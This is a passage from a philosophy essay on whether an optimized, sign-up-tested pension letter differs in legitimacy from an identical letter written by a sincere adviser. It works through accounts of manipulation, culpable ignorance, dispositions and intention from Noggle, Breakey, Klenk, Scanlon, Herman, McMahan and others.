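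The identical-message objection also appeals to a possibility, that a sincere writer could have written the system's letter. This may be enough to make the letter legitimate if legitimacy is like truth, but if it is like ownership, we need to know what actually happened.

Nozick's wider theory is controversial, but one can reject it and still agree about the thief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that the theory competes with others that judge a distribution by its pattern or end state.

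Essays are a closer comparison, because they are texts. Suppose two students hand in identical essays, and one copied from the other. The argument works equally well in both copies, but only one student earned the mark, and the teacher can't find out which by rereading them. Queloz finds the same structure in politics and law, where a decision's authority can depend on the procedure that produced it. A law that parliament passed differs in authority from an identical text that a clerk slipped into the statute book.

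A defender of the objection can fairly reply that in each of these cases somebody broke a rule that we can state without mentioning identical texts or objects. The thief took things without their owners' consent, the student ignored the requirement to hand in her own work, and the clerk bypassed the vote. Where there is no such rule, the same kind of history is harmless. A lawyer who copies a clause from an old contract does nothing wrong, and her client might object to paying for a new one. So if the history of the system's letter makes it illegitimate, a critic should be able to name the rule that optimization breaks.

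The critic can't assume the rule "Don't send optimized messages", since that is what the critic is trying to establish. The rule also looks too broad. Suppose a hospital tests several versions of an appointment reminder and keeps the one that brings in the most patients. Few people would say that the hospital wrongs the patients who receive that version.

### What rule optimization might break

One candidate is a rule against claiming authority from a history that never happened. Personal advice gets much of its authority from somebody having considered the matter and reached a judgment. If the company sends its winning letter under an adviser's name, with the words "I recommend", it claims a judgment that perhaps nobody made. This misrepresentation is a real fault, but the company could largely correct it by stating plainly how it chose the letter. An optimized advertisement that nobody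 mistakes for personal advice doesn't break this rule.

In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that persuasion can be wrong even when it works entirely through reasons. On their account, one person rationally persuades another if the persuader gets the other to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, the other adopts it because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. By "wrong" they mean *pro tanto* wrong, so that something counts against the act, though other considerations may outweigh it. They list five features that plausibly make influence wrong: it interferes with the target's autonomy, leads the target into a mistake, fails to treat the target as an equal, causes harm, or comes from someone who lacks the standing to exert it. They then look for these features in cases of rational persuasion.

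In one case, Charles wants to know whether a shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is unexpectedly closed, but she wants him to believe it is open. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this hour, that the sign in the window gives the usual opening times, and that several regular customers have mentioned no closure. All of this is true, and all of it is evidence. A neighbour who hadn't walked past the shop could do Charles a favour by telling him the same things. Daphne therefore breaks the rule against misleading people because of what she knows, not because of what she says. Whether a company that optimizes a letter breaks the same rule depends on what it has learned about the letter.

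Another case concerns standing. Bertha has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, offers her strong but unsolicited arguments for one option. Mitchell and Douglas think that Alice may be acting wrongly even if her reasons are excellent, whereas a close friend could perhaps say the same things without overstepping. If they are right, whether it is legitimate to send a message can't depend only on its text. But the case doesn't help a critic of optimization much, because Alice would be overstepping whether or not she had tested her arguments on other people first.

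The case closest to the pension letters comes from the philosopher Claudia Mills. A politician talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He mentions it to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, but leaves out his plan to cut government funding for AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event, and it is reasonable to concentrate on what an audience considers most important. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he didn't choose his topics this way. They argue that his conservative listeners may care about gay rights as much as they care about jobs, and that he avoids the subject because it would lose him votes.

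Their reply suggests a rule that optimization really might break. Under this rule, you should choose which reasons to give people by what matters to them, not by what will move them. The adviser followed the rule when she left out the fees, even if she applied it badly. The company didn't, because it chose its reasons by sign-ups. The rule can distinguish the adviser from the company even though their letters are identical, since a politician who sincerely tried to address his audience's main concerns might give the same speech as the one who counted votes.

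Defenders of the objection can resist this rule. Mitchell and Douglas complain that the politician misleads his audiences and that he fails to treat them as equals. His speech would mislead just as much if he had left the subject out innocently, so the first complaint applies equally to a sincere speaker who gives the same speech. That leaves the lack of respect, and Mitchell and Douglas are fairly cautious about it. A saver who receives exactly the letter a respectful adviser would have sent him might wonder what he has to complain about. The hospital case is also a problem for the rule, because the hospital chose its wording by what moved people. Perhaps the rule applies only when the choice concerns which facts to include, or when the sender's interests may differ from the reader's.

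Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, instead locates the wrong in the online environment. Replying to Mitchell and Douglas, Marin gives the example of someone who searches online for a healthier diet and finds two camps that disagree about which blood-fat measure matters more. Both camps can cite scientific studies, and the person can't judge which reasons are stronger, so they may end up following whichever camp reached them first. If the environment makes persuasion wrongful, two identical letters that reach the same savers in the same environment are equally suspect, as the objection predicts.

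The rule about choosing reasons is plausible but disputed, so a critic can't take it for granted. In general, the critic needs a link between the origin and the property in question, and there are two kinds. The origin may be *part of* the property, as the theft is part of what makes the bicycle stolen. In that case, examining the bicycle can't replace knowing its history. Or the origin may be *evidence of* the property, as a good look at the cat is evidence that a belief about it is true. Such evidence matters less as people become able to check the thing directly, which is why Kekulé's dream stopped mattering.

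A critic who reports only that the letter won a sign-up test has supplied neither kind of link. The critic could supply one by citing what the company knew when it sent the letter, what it would have sent if the reasons for switching had been bad, or what other letters the same process tends to produce.

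## The reply from what the sender knows

Suppose both pension letters tell savers, "The same manager has run this fund for ten years", but the manager resigned last week. The adviser hasn't heard about the resignation, so she has made an honest mistake. Somebody at the company who knows about it and sends the sentence anyway is lying.

The same sentence can be honest from one sender and manipulative from another because they know different things. This reply works against the same-reading version of the objection, which lets the senders' knowledge differ, but not against the same-mind version, which doesn't. It also avoids the charge of genetic fallacy fairly easily, because what a sender knows when sending a message is a fact about the sending, not about the history of the text. But on this reply, optimization matters only if it changes what the sender knows.

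### Accounts that depend on the sender's view

Several accounts of manipulation support the reply. Under Claudia Mills's 1995 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows they are bad. Someone who passes on the same reasons in good faith is mistaken, but isn't manipulating anyone by this definition.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) extends the idea beyond reasons. He pictures a manipulator adjusting three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. He thinks each has its ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone further from these ideals. In one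 of his examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to feel a little sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her.

People can also manipulate by leaving things out. Noggle's example is a charity scam that collects money for a good cause without mentioning that most of it goes on overheads, including large salaries. The pension letters look rather similar. But Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own ideals, so on this account the adviser doesn't manipulate. One of Noggle's reasons is that people could otherwise manipulate others without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid something that people can't tell they are doing.

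The political scientist Keith Dowding sets a stricter standard in *Power and Persuasion* (2015). As Noggle explains it, persuasion is free of coercion and manipulation if it meets two conditions. The persuader must want the listener to accept a claim for the same reasons the persuader does, and must intend that they learn the truth together or reach some agreement. Dowding later added that an appeal to emotion should rest on whatever produced the same emotion in the persuader. Noggle imagines a politician who fears immigration because immigrants might become citizens and vote for the other party, but who frightens voters by portraying immigrants as potential criminals. She breaks Dowding's rule, though someone who really was afraid of crime could give the same speech without breaking it.

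Dowding concedes that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets his conditions. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield objects that they also rule out the innocent practice of offering people reasons that they accept and you don't. In response, Dowding and Oprea relax the rule in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024). Senders must think that their reasons support the claim but needn't act on those reasons themselves, so a teetotaller can recommend beer from a small local brewery. Senders must also intend to give relevant, truthful information and must not hide anything that bears on their intentions. Dowding and Oprea suggest that senders ask themselves what they would want to know before making the decision. Someone at the pension company who asked this about her own savings would probably want to know the fees.

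A message can be designed to get results and still meet this standard. The British tax office added a true sentence to its letters to people who owed tax, saying that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time, and the payment rate rose by 4.5%. For Dowding and Oprea, whether the letter was manipulative depends on whether the officials responsible believed the sentence and thought it was relevant and a suitable reason to pay. They find it plausible that the letter meets the standard.

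### Accounts that ask whether the reasons are bad

Other accounts don't consider what the sender thinks of the reasons. Hanna and Sunstein ask whether the target's new belief or reason is in fact faulty. The political scientist James Fishkin, whom Noggle quotes, asks whether a message is intended to change someone's views in a way they would reject if they thought about it under good conditions. The sentence about the fund manager does badly on these tests no matter who sends it.

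According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill thinks we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently here. This seems plausible. A saver might well say of the adviser, "She didn't manipulate me, she just got it wrong." Yet people call a gambling app manipulative without asking what its designers believe. *When liars are considered honest* (Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split in politics, where honesty can rest on sincerity or on accuracy.

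If Barnhill is right, studying the word won't settle the dispute. Noggle's distinction between *acting manipulatively* and *being manipulated* helps more. The mixed-up mail room is a good reason to think that the company's readers weren't manipulated any more than the adviser's, but not that the two senders acted alike, since two people can repeat the same falsehood when only one of them is lying.

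### What a sign-up test can teach the sender

At least three kinds of knowledge could matter in the pension case. A sender might know that:

- a claim in the letter is false;
- the letter omits a fact that savers would want to know, such as the fees;
- this wording brings in more sign-ups than the alternatives.

A sign-up test is designed to find out which wording sells best. It can't show whether the fund earned 6% a year, because the number of sign-ups doesn't depend on the fund's records. But if some variants put the return at 6%, others at 8% and others at 9%, at most one figure is right. Anyone who reads them all can tell that the system is making some of the figures up, without knowing which.

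A test can reveal more about the fees if somebody looks at the full results. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 variants mention the fees, and the winner doesn't. The win alone means little, since a variant that omits them would win about 80% of the time even if mentioning them made no difference. But suppose each variant went to 500 savers, and 2% signed up when the letter mentioned the fees, compared with 3% when it didn't. That is 2,000 sign-ups from 100,000 letters against 12,000 from 400,000, a gap far too large to be chance.

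Perhaps the sentence about fees just made the letters duller. The company could check by adding an equally long and dull sentence about something else. If that sentence didn't make the letters less effective, the most likely explanation is that savers consider the fees a reason not to switch. The company would then know that its winning letter omits something its readers care about.

Knowing only that a wording sells is much less damning. The hospital that tests its appointment reminders knows which one works best, but that gives it no reason to think the reminder misleads anyone. On Mills's and Noggle's accounts, a sender who knows what works manipulates people only if she also thinks the reasons she gives are bad or the message will mislead readers.

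### Hiding evidence from people for their own good

People at the company might see these results and still believe that savers should switch. Perhaps they expect the new fund to perform well enough to justify its fees, and think that savers who read about the fees overreact. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) calls hiding evidence for this sort of reason *rational manipulation*. In its main example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to, so she avoids mentioning them.

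Breakey's definition has five conditions:

1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of some accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out because she is concerned that it could mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

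Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if her position is correct. Bob would presumably want to decide for himself what the facts show, and he can't agree to her strategy because it works only if he doesn't know about it.

Breakey's definition covers cases that Noggle's leaves out. If Anna thinks the facts are irrelevant, she is keeping Bob's attention on what matters by her own standards, so on Noggle's account she isn't manipulating him. For Breakey, it is enough that she expects *Bob* to find them relevant. This helps a critic of optimized messages, because a sign-up test can be a good way to find out what readers consider relevant.

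The definition also distinguishes the company's staff from the adviser. Breakey doesn't require persuaders to search their minds for contrary evidence, and he lets them use limited space for the points they think most important. The adviser left out the fees because she thought them unimportant, not because she feared savers' reaction. Breakey also accepts that someone who writes for a wide audience can't address every reader's particular concerns. But a writer may be manipulating her typical readers if she knows they would care about something and hides it, or puts it in the fine print, so that they will accept her thesis.

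The condition about expectations excuses many optimized messages. People expect salespeople and politicians to present one side, so a saver who recognizes the company's letter as an advertisement has reason to look elsewhere for the drawbacks. He has no such reason if the letter looks like impartial advice. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is still possible when the persuader considers her role obvious but the reader has reason to see it differently.

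A message that fails one of the five conditions isn't automatically acceptable. If the company's staff don't believe in the fund and hide the fees just to make money, they don't meet the sincerity condition, but they are hardly more innocent than Anna.

### Sincere writers who know what works

An adviser who has written to clients for twenty years may know as much as the company about what makes people switch. Suppose she notices that clients lose interest when she mentions fees, and she stops mentioning them because she still thinks her fund is the best choice. She now meets Breakey's conditions if her clients expect frank advice, although she has never run a sign-up test. If her experience counts as a slow kind of optimization, then a great many sincere writers are optimizers too.

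Using knowledge of what works can also be innocent. Noggle considers someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering what the speaker takes to be its proper weight. He doesn't count this as manipulation, even though it works partly through emotion. Similarly, the adviser might open with a story about a retired couple because she knows savers skip tables of figures and she wants them to think seriously about retirement.

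The reply implies that some letters nobody tested are wrong to send, and that some messages chosen for their effect are acceptable. This will disappoint a critic who objects to optimization as such, but one who mainly cares about honesty may be content with it.

Optimization could still make dishonesty easier to prove. Noggle points out that to decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle doubts that we can often establish such things about strangers. But a company that tests its letters may have a file showing that the fees put savers off, and a list of the people who opened it, while the adviser's impressions of her clients leave no such record.

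### Senders with no view of the truth

The reply has more trouble with a sender that knows nothing about the truth. A program that generates letters and ranks them by sign-ups may have no opinion about whether savers should switch. (Researchers can test whether trained models recognize their own fabrications.) Such a program doesn't manipulate anyone on Mills's account, because it doesn't know that its reasons are bad, or on Noggle's, because it isn't trying to lead savers astray. So the reply seems to excuse the kind of sender that worries critics most.

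Noggle accepts similar results for people. On his account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't acting manipulatively, even if he is to blame for holding his false beliefs. The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested a counterexample, a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle replied that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though he seemed to doubt that many such advertisers exist. He added that the advertiser's conduct could still be wrong for other reasons. This matters because the identical-message objection is about whether messages are legitimate, and a message can be illegitimate without being manipulative.

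Dowding's rule is stricter than Mills's definition, which applies only to senders who believe that their reasons are bad. Dowding requires senders to accept the reasons they offer, so a sender with no opinion about a reason breaks his rule but doesn't meet Mills's definition. Dowding's original conditions were only sufficient for persuasion to be free of manipulation, so a sender who breaks them hasn't necessarily manipulated anyone. But Dowding and Oprea present their revised conditions as necessary too, which brings their view close to theories that define manipulation as indifference to reasons.

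*An argument for moral evidentialism* (Weber 2024) relies on a related rule that people must not assert what their evidence doesn't suggest. A sender who claims a 6% return without evidence for it breaks this rule even if the figure happens to be correct. The rule doesn't obviously forbid omitting the fees, because a letter that omits them may assert nothing about them.

### What the company ought to have known

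Even if the program has no opinions, people chose its score and sent out its letters. But their knowledge may be divided among them. An analyst sees that the variants that mention fees did badly, but doesn't know how high the fees are. The product team sets the fees and never sees the letters. A manager reads the winning letter, finds nothing false in it and approves it. In Meta's system, the human reviewers see the texts before the live test, so they can't yet know which one will win.

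Noggle raises this problem for campaign advertisements and speeches with many authors. He asks whether everyone involved must regard the reasons as bad, or most of the people involved, or only whoever makes the final decision or delivers the message. Each of these answers clears the pension company, because nobody there knows enough to realize that the letter misleads savers.

A natural response is that somebody should have known. *Culpable ignorance* is ignorance that a person is to blame for, usually because she ought to have found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to make it avoid manipulative ways of dealing with users, even if the designer didn't intend any manipulation.

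The pension company seems a good example of culpable ignorance. It charges the fees, so it can easily find out what they are and check whether a letter mentions them. Savers could lose a lot of money, and the company chose a score that ignores whether they end up better off. The hospital has far less to investigate before it sends a reminder.

A duty to check is compatible with Noggle's point about forbidding only what people can recognize in their own conduct, because people can tell whether they have checked a letter. The duty also removes an incentive to avoid knowledge. If only actual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by deleting the losing variants' scores before anyone read them, even though whoever deleted them for that purpose would know what she was doing.

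The adviser may be culpably ignorant too. Pensions are her job, so she could have worked out what the fees would cost a saver. If she should have realized that they matter, then she and the company were both careless in sending the same defective letter, and they deserve the same verdict, as the objection predicts. The company's ignorance is harder to excuse if its own test showed that savers care about the fees, since the adviser had no such evidence. If none of the thousand variants mentioned the fees, this difference disappears, though it still counts against the company that it set the fees itself.

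So culpable ignorance is only a partial explanation. It can explain why the company is at fault when nobody there knew that the letter was misleading, but the fault is carelessness, which a company can show without running a sign-up test. A careful company that runs the test can also avoid that fault. Suppose someone there compares the winning letter with the losing ones, looks for facts that savers would want, and reasonably concludes that nothing important is missing. She is in much the same position as the adviser who read her assistant's draft and sent it in good faith, even though the company chose the words by their score.

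## The reply from the dispositions the sender reveals

A company can be unaware of any fault in its letter and still have been willing to send a faulty one. If the new fund had been a bad choice for savers, the adviser wouldn't have recommended it, whereas the system would have tested another thousand variants and sent whichever brought in the most sign-ups. According to this reply, that difference counts against the company even if the fund is good and the two letters match word for word.

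A sender's dispositions are what it would do in other circumstances. The company has them when it sends the letter, so a critic who appeals to them isn't judging the letter by its past. The thousand variants still matter, but only as evidence that the company would probably have sent a worse letter if that letter had brought in more sign-ups. The reply has no force against the same-mind version of the objection, because the adviser who unknowingly sends the winning draft on Tuesday would have thrown it away if she had thought it was bad advice.

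### If the fund had been bad, or the letter

"Would you have sent this if the fund had been bad?" is a rough test. An adviser who believes every brochure would have recommended a bad fund in good faith, so it is fairer to ask what she would have done if she had *realized* the fund was bad. Even by that test, the adviser in the pension case has a blind spot, because she thinks the fees don't matter and might have sent the same letter if they had been twice as high.

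Michael Klenk's test varies the method of influence instead of the fund. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he proposes that manipulators would not have chosen a different method even if theirs had failed to reveal reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do, and to do it because they recognize those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this, as can arguments.

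The company violates this conditional because it would have sent the winning letter even if the letter had given savers no reason to switch, as long as it still won. The adviser satisfies the conditional because she would have rewritten a letter she thought told her clients nothing useful.

Klenk's test and the rough one can give different results. A school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wouldn't promote food he thought was bad for them, but Klenk still regards him as a manipulator, because he chose the placement for its effect and not because it shows pupils why they should eat well. A marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new drug can avoid manipulating people without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past. So an adviser who cares about her clients' interests could still manipulate them into a good fund, while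 a company that doesn't care whether savers prosper could avoid manipulating them by choosing its letters for how well they explain the fund.

The conditional has trouble with people who respond only to reasons. Klenk imagines that you can influence Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Since every available method reveals reasons, even a complete cynic would seem unable to manipulate him. Klenk therefore adds a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact have revealed reasons, and counts anyone who violates either condition as a manipulator. This doesn't seem to help, because a proof reveals reasons to Spock whoever sends it, so the cynic still doesn't count as a manipulator. The new condition also makes a sincere adviser a manipulator if their letter happens to explain nothing.

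Klenk's later definition, which asks whether the aim of revealing reasons *explains* the choice of means, handles both cases better. The cynic sends proofs because nothing else works on Spock. The adviser chose her sentences to inform people, even if she did it badly. Klenk also now calls what manipulators have in common "indifference" instead of "carelessness", because the older word made them sound lazy. The new word suits the pension company, which writes its letters very carefully but doesn't care whether savers learn anything from them.

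### Tracking reasons and taking risks

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as a "process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A thermometer tracks temperature because its reading would change if the temperature did. Similarly, the adviser's recommendation tracks at least some of the reasons for switching, since she would withdraw it if the fund's returns collapsed.

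The sign-up test measures what savers respond to, which can overlap with the reasons they have if they are well informed. If the newspapers reported that the fund was collapsing, every version of the letter would do badly and the company would presumably give up. But savers who don't know the fees can't respond to them, so the winning letter would stay just as popular if the fees rose.

The adviser's letter doesn't track the fees either. The word "deliberately" in Gorin's definition clears her, because she overlooked the fees by mistake. It is less clear what the word implies about the company. Somebody deliberately chose to score letters by sign-ups, and the fees affect that score only if a variant mentions them. If nobody at the company thought about this, it seems a stretch to say the company deliberately failed to track reasons.

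Marcia Baron's standard of recklessness is less demanding, and on her view you needn't be aware that you are trying to get someone to do what you want. The encyclopedia supports the point about awareness with an example from Kate Manne. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she feels, neglect her. In Manne's telling, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Similarly, managers who sincerely believe they are helping people save for retirement might still be manipulating them. But recklessness usually means taking a risk that you have some inkling of, so a company with no reason to suspect that its letters might mislead anyone isn't reckless in this sense.

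Baron also describes manipulativeness as a vice, in Aristotle's sense of a bad trait that lies at one extreme. A manipulative person goes too far in how much she tries to influence others, how she does it, whom she tries to influence or what ends she pursues. Someone at the opposite extreme keeps quiet when he should speak up, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. An adviser who never warned clients about a failing pension would also have this fault.

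Since a vice is a settled trait, one letter is poor evidence of it. A company's practice of picking every letter for every product by sign-ups alone is much better evidence. But according to the encyclopedia, Baron's account may not be enough to identify manipulation by itself. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after you have asked him to stop is going too far, yet he doesn't seem to be manipulating you. A manipulative person can also send an entirely decent letter.

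### Scanlon on what intentions are relevant to

A general argument from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon threatens this whole reply. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he separates the permissibility of an act from its *meaning*, the significance that the agent's reasons for doing it have for the agent and other people. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his reason reflects terribly on him.

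Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* that Scanlon thinks people confuse two questions. The *deliberative* question is whether someone may do a certain thing. The *critical* question is whether, in deciding to do it, they gave the right considerations the right weight. Breaking a promise is normally wrong because you made the promise. If you broke it out of selfishness, that is a further criticism of how you decided.

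In *Intention and Permissibility* by Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon uses an example derived from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A commander asks the prime minister whether he may carry out a raid. It will destroy a munitions plant and kill some civilians, which will probably weaken public support for the war. It would be strange for the prime minister to answer that it depends on which of these effects the commander intends.

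If a manager at the pension company asks whether she may send the winning letter, it would be just as strange to tell her that the answer depends on whether she would have sent it if the fund had been bad. We would want to know whether the letter's claims are true, how high the fees are and what savers already know. On Scanlon's view, the company and the adviser may both send the letter unless it leaves out something that savers need, in which case neither should.

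The company's indifference is still a ground for blame. Scanlon thinks that blaming people means judging that their attitudes have damaged their relations with others, and changing your own attitude towards them accordingly. A saver who finds out how the company chooses its letters can reasonably stop treating them as advice. This explains why he might feel betrayed by the company and not by the adviser, even if the company did nothing impermissible.

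Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes affect permissibility, and Lillehammer describes three ways in which they can.

- **Prediction.** Someone's intentions can be relevant to what is likely to happen. A person who breaks a promise in order to hurt you may well go on to hurt you in other ways.
- **Expression.** People sometimes present themselves as having certain reasons. Scanlon's example is someone who pretends to be worried about a rich relative's health in the hope of an inheritance.
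- **Expectation.** People sometimes enter a relationship only because they assume that the other person has certain reasons. The relative may be generous only because she believes the concern is real.

Scanlon thinks the underlying wrong in cases of expression and expectation is misleading people about your intentions or taking advantage of their mistakes about those intentions. A company that passes off its letter as an adviser's personal judgment commits this wrong too.

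A sender's disposition is more interesting as a predictor of what the sender will do next, because a letter often starts a conversation. If a saver phones to ask whether there is anything else he should know, the adviser answers as well as she can, while the company's call centre reads from a script that the company also chose for the sign-ups it produced. A sender's disposition can therefore affect what happens to savers even if it makes no difference to the letter. But a defender of the objection can reply that the two savers then have different experiences, whereas the same-reading version compares letters that have the same effect on each reader.

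### Whether we can choose our reasons

Scanlon argues in part that permissibility applies only to options we can choose between, and we can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, discusses Scanlon's example of a woman who rescues a man she hates, only because his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on his campaign. Surely she may save him. She can't simply decide to be moved by his need for help, so Scanlon concludes that she may save him for the reason she has.

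Lillehammer objects that this proves too much. To choose a means, we also have to judge that there is enough reason for it. If such a judgment prevents us from choosing our ends, it should also prevent us from choosing our means, and then nothing anyone does as a means to an end could be impermissible. Pruss (2020), in *reasons as construals*, suspects that the argument uses "reasons I take myself to have" in two different senses.

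The argument does little to protect a company that optimizes letters, even if it works for people. Although nobody can simply decide to find fees important, a company can choose to score its letters by something other than sign-ups, and that choice is an ordinary act. For Scanlon, an act is permissible if some principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. Savers have good grounds to reject a principle that lets companies send them whatever sells best without checking it. So even someone who accepts Scanlon's view of intentions can say that the company shouldn't have adopted this policy. This doesn't settle whether the company may send a particular letter that turns out to be fine.

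### Herman and McMahan

Barbara Herman rejects what she calls the "acts-not-motives" view. According to a Pomona College course page, she thinks motives come from reasoning, and since we can reason as we should, we can have a duty to have good motives. One of her examples closely resembles the pension case. An emergency doctor follows the rule "treat the white patients first", and on his shift the most badly injured patients all happen to be white. He treats the same people in the same order as a fair doctor would, but he would have made a black patient with worse injuries wait.

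Herman thinks that the doctor acts wrongly. By the same reasoning, the company acts wrongly when it sends a good letter because of a bad rule. The course page's author finds the doctor a fairly persuasive example but isn't sure about some of Herman's others, including one in which a person forgets a promise but still turns up where she promised to be.

Scanlon could reply that the hospital should remove the doctor because his rule is dangerous, but that it would have been wrong for him to treat today's patients in a different order. The doctor's rule also expresses contempt for some of his patients, while a company that picks letters by how many sign-ups they produce may feel no contempt for anyone. These are reasons to hesitate before applying Herman's verdict to the company, although her general view does seem to imply that it applies.

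McMahan also thinks that intentions affect permissibility, and offers an answer to the puzzle about the prime minister. People who ask whether they may do something usually haven't settled on an intention yet, so it would be odd to tell them to look inward for one. But a bomber who already plans to kill children to terrorize the enemy can sensibly ask whether he may act *for that reason*. McMahan would tell him that he may not, even if another bomber could permissibly hit the same target to destroy a military facility, knowing that the same children would die.

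The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the victims can't point to anything affecting *them* that makes the terror bombing worse. A saver who gets the company's letter seems to be in the same position. McMahan answers with a case about killing and letting die. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and you may refuse to rescue him because the recoil of your only gun would break several of your bones. It seems you may not shoot the man yourself first so that hospitals can use his organs to save several other people, even though he would have died at the same time anyway. If so, a fact about the agent can make an act impermissible without making the victim any worse off.

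McMahan's view is of limited help to a critic of the company, because it condemns only *wrongful* intentions. The woman who rescues a man to keep money from her opponent's campaign does nothing wrong, and neither does someone who refrains from stealing only to stay out of prison. Wanting to sell pensions isn't a wrongful aim either. McMahan's view would condemn the company if someone there intended to mislead savers in order to sell to them, but a company that just doesn't care whether savers understand the fund has no such intention. A critic who objects to indifference itself needs something closer to Herman's view.

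### Systems without intentions

A sign-up test has no reasons of its own, but it does have dispositions in the thin sense that sugar is disposed to dissolve in water. Investigators could test them fairly easily by giving the system the facts about a fund that charges 0.2% a year, then about one that charges 2%, and seeing whether its letters change. They can't do this as cleanly with the adviser, who would remember the first letter when she wrote the second. Klenk's account of manipulation depends on what an influencer would have chosen under other conditions, so he suggests that causal models could help to identify it.

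It matters which system they test. If the company's staff would have thrown out any letter for a bad fund, the company as a whole has a better disposition than its sign-up test does.

Whether a system without intentions can manipulate people is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives several possible verdicts on its example of an algorithm that keeps whatever raises engagement or sales. We could say that manipulation never requires a state of mind, or that it always does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. The encyclopedia suggests that many people will dislike both answers. We could instead say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense or, as Sven Nyholm suggests, that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". On Klenk's account, the influence is manipulation if it is exerted without concern for how it works on people. We could also blame a designer who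 took too little care.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) presents an account of manipulation by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson that doesn't require intentions. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows users in the United States extremist videos that urge insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers find the videos repulsive but can't stop watching. The engineer had no idea this would happen, yet something seems to have manipulated these viewers.

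Defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making would include too much. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly has a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that a feature or behaviour is manipulative only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning also helps to explain why it is there. The algorithm recommends extremist videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face. The encyclopedia mentions this account as one on which technologies manipulate in a looser sense, but Pepp and colleagues conclude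 that algorithms really can manipulate people.

If they are right, two identical letters can differ in whether they manipulate. Suppose the variants that mentioned the fees lost because savers who read about them hesitated. The winning letter then omits the fees partly because the omission stopped savers from weighing them. If keeping a relevant fact from people counts as bypassing their reasoning, the company's letter manipulates savers. The adviser's doesn't, since she left out the fees because she thought they were unimportant. But if none of the thousand variants mentioned the fees, the omission wasn't selected for its effect, and the company's letter is no more manipulative than hers in this respect.

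The account is harder to apply when an AI system imitates people. Carroll and colleagues note that developers often train AI systems to imitate human data. A model trained this way might use a misleading sales phrase just because it is common. The phrase's effect on readers would then explain the model's use of it only indirectly, and only if salespeople had made the phrase common because it worked.

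A defender of the objection can accept all this as a theory of the word "manipulation" and still ask why a saver should care. The Daniel case shows that we don't call every unfortunate influence manipulative, but not that the system's letter wrongs a saver more than the adviser's does. Pepp and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for their account. They want to prevent some manipulation by algorithms and establish who is responsible for it, and they conclude that companies should take proper precautions before releasing such systems.

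### The letter, the sending and the sender

The reply gives a good reason to think less of a company that would have sent anything that sold, but no reason to condemn the letter itself, because a disposition to send worse letters isn't a fault in this one. Whether the company also acted wrongly in sending the letter depends on the dispute between Scanlon and his critics. If Herman is right, it acted wrongly even if the letter was excellent. If Scanlon is right, it did so only if it misled savers about its motives, or if its indifference affected how it later treated them.

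Klenk's account doesn't resolve this dispute. He thinks manipulation is wrong only where the norms of a situation call for persuasion instead, and that lovers, for example, may sometimes manipulate each other without doing wrong. The company could therefore admit that its letters are manipulative by his definition but deny that advertisers owe savers anything better.

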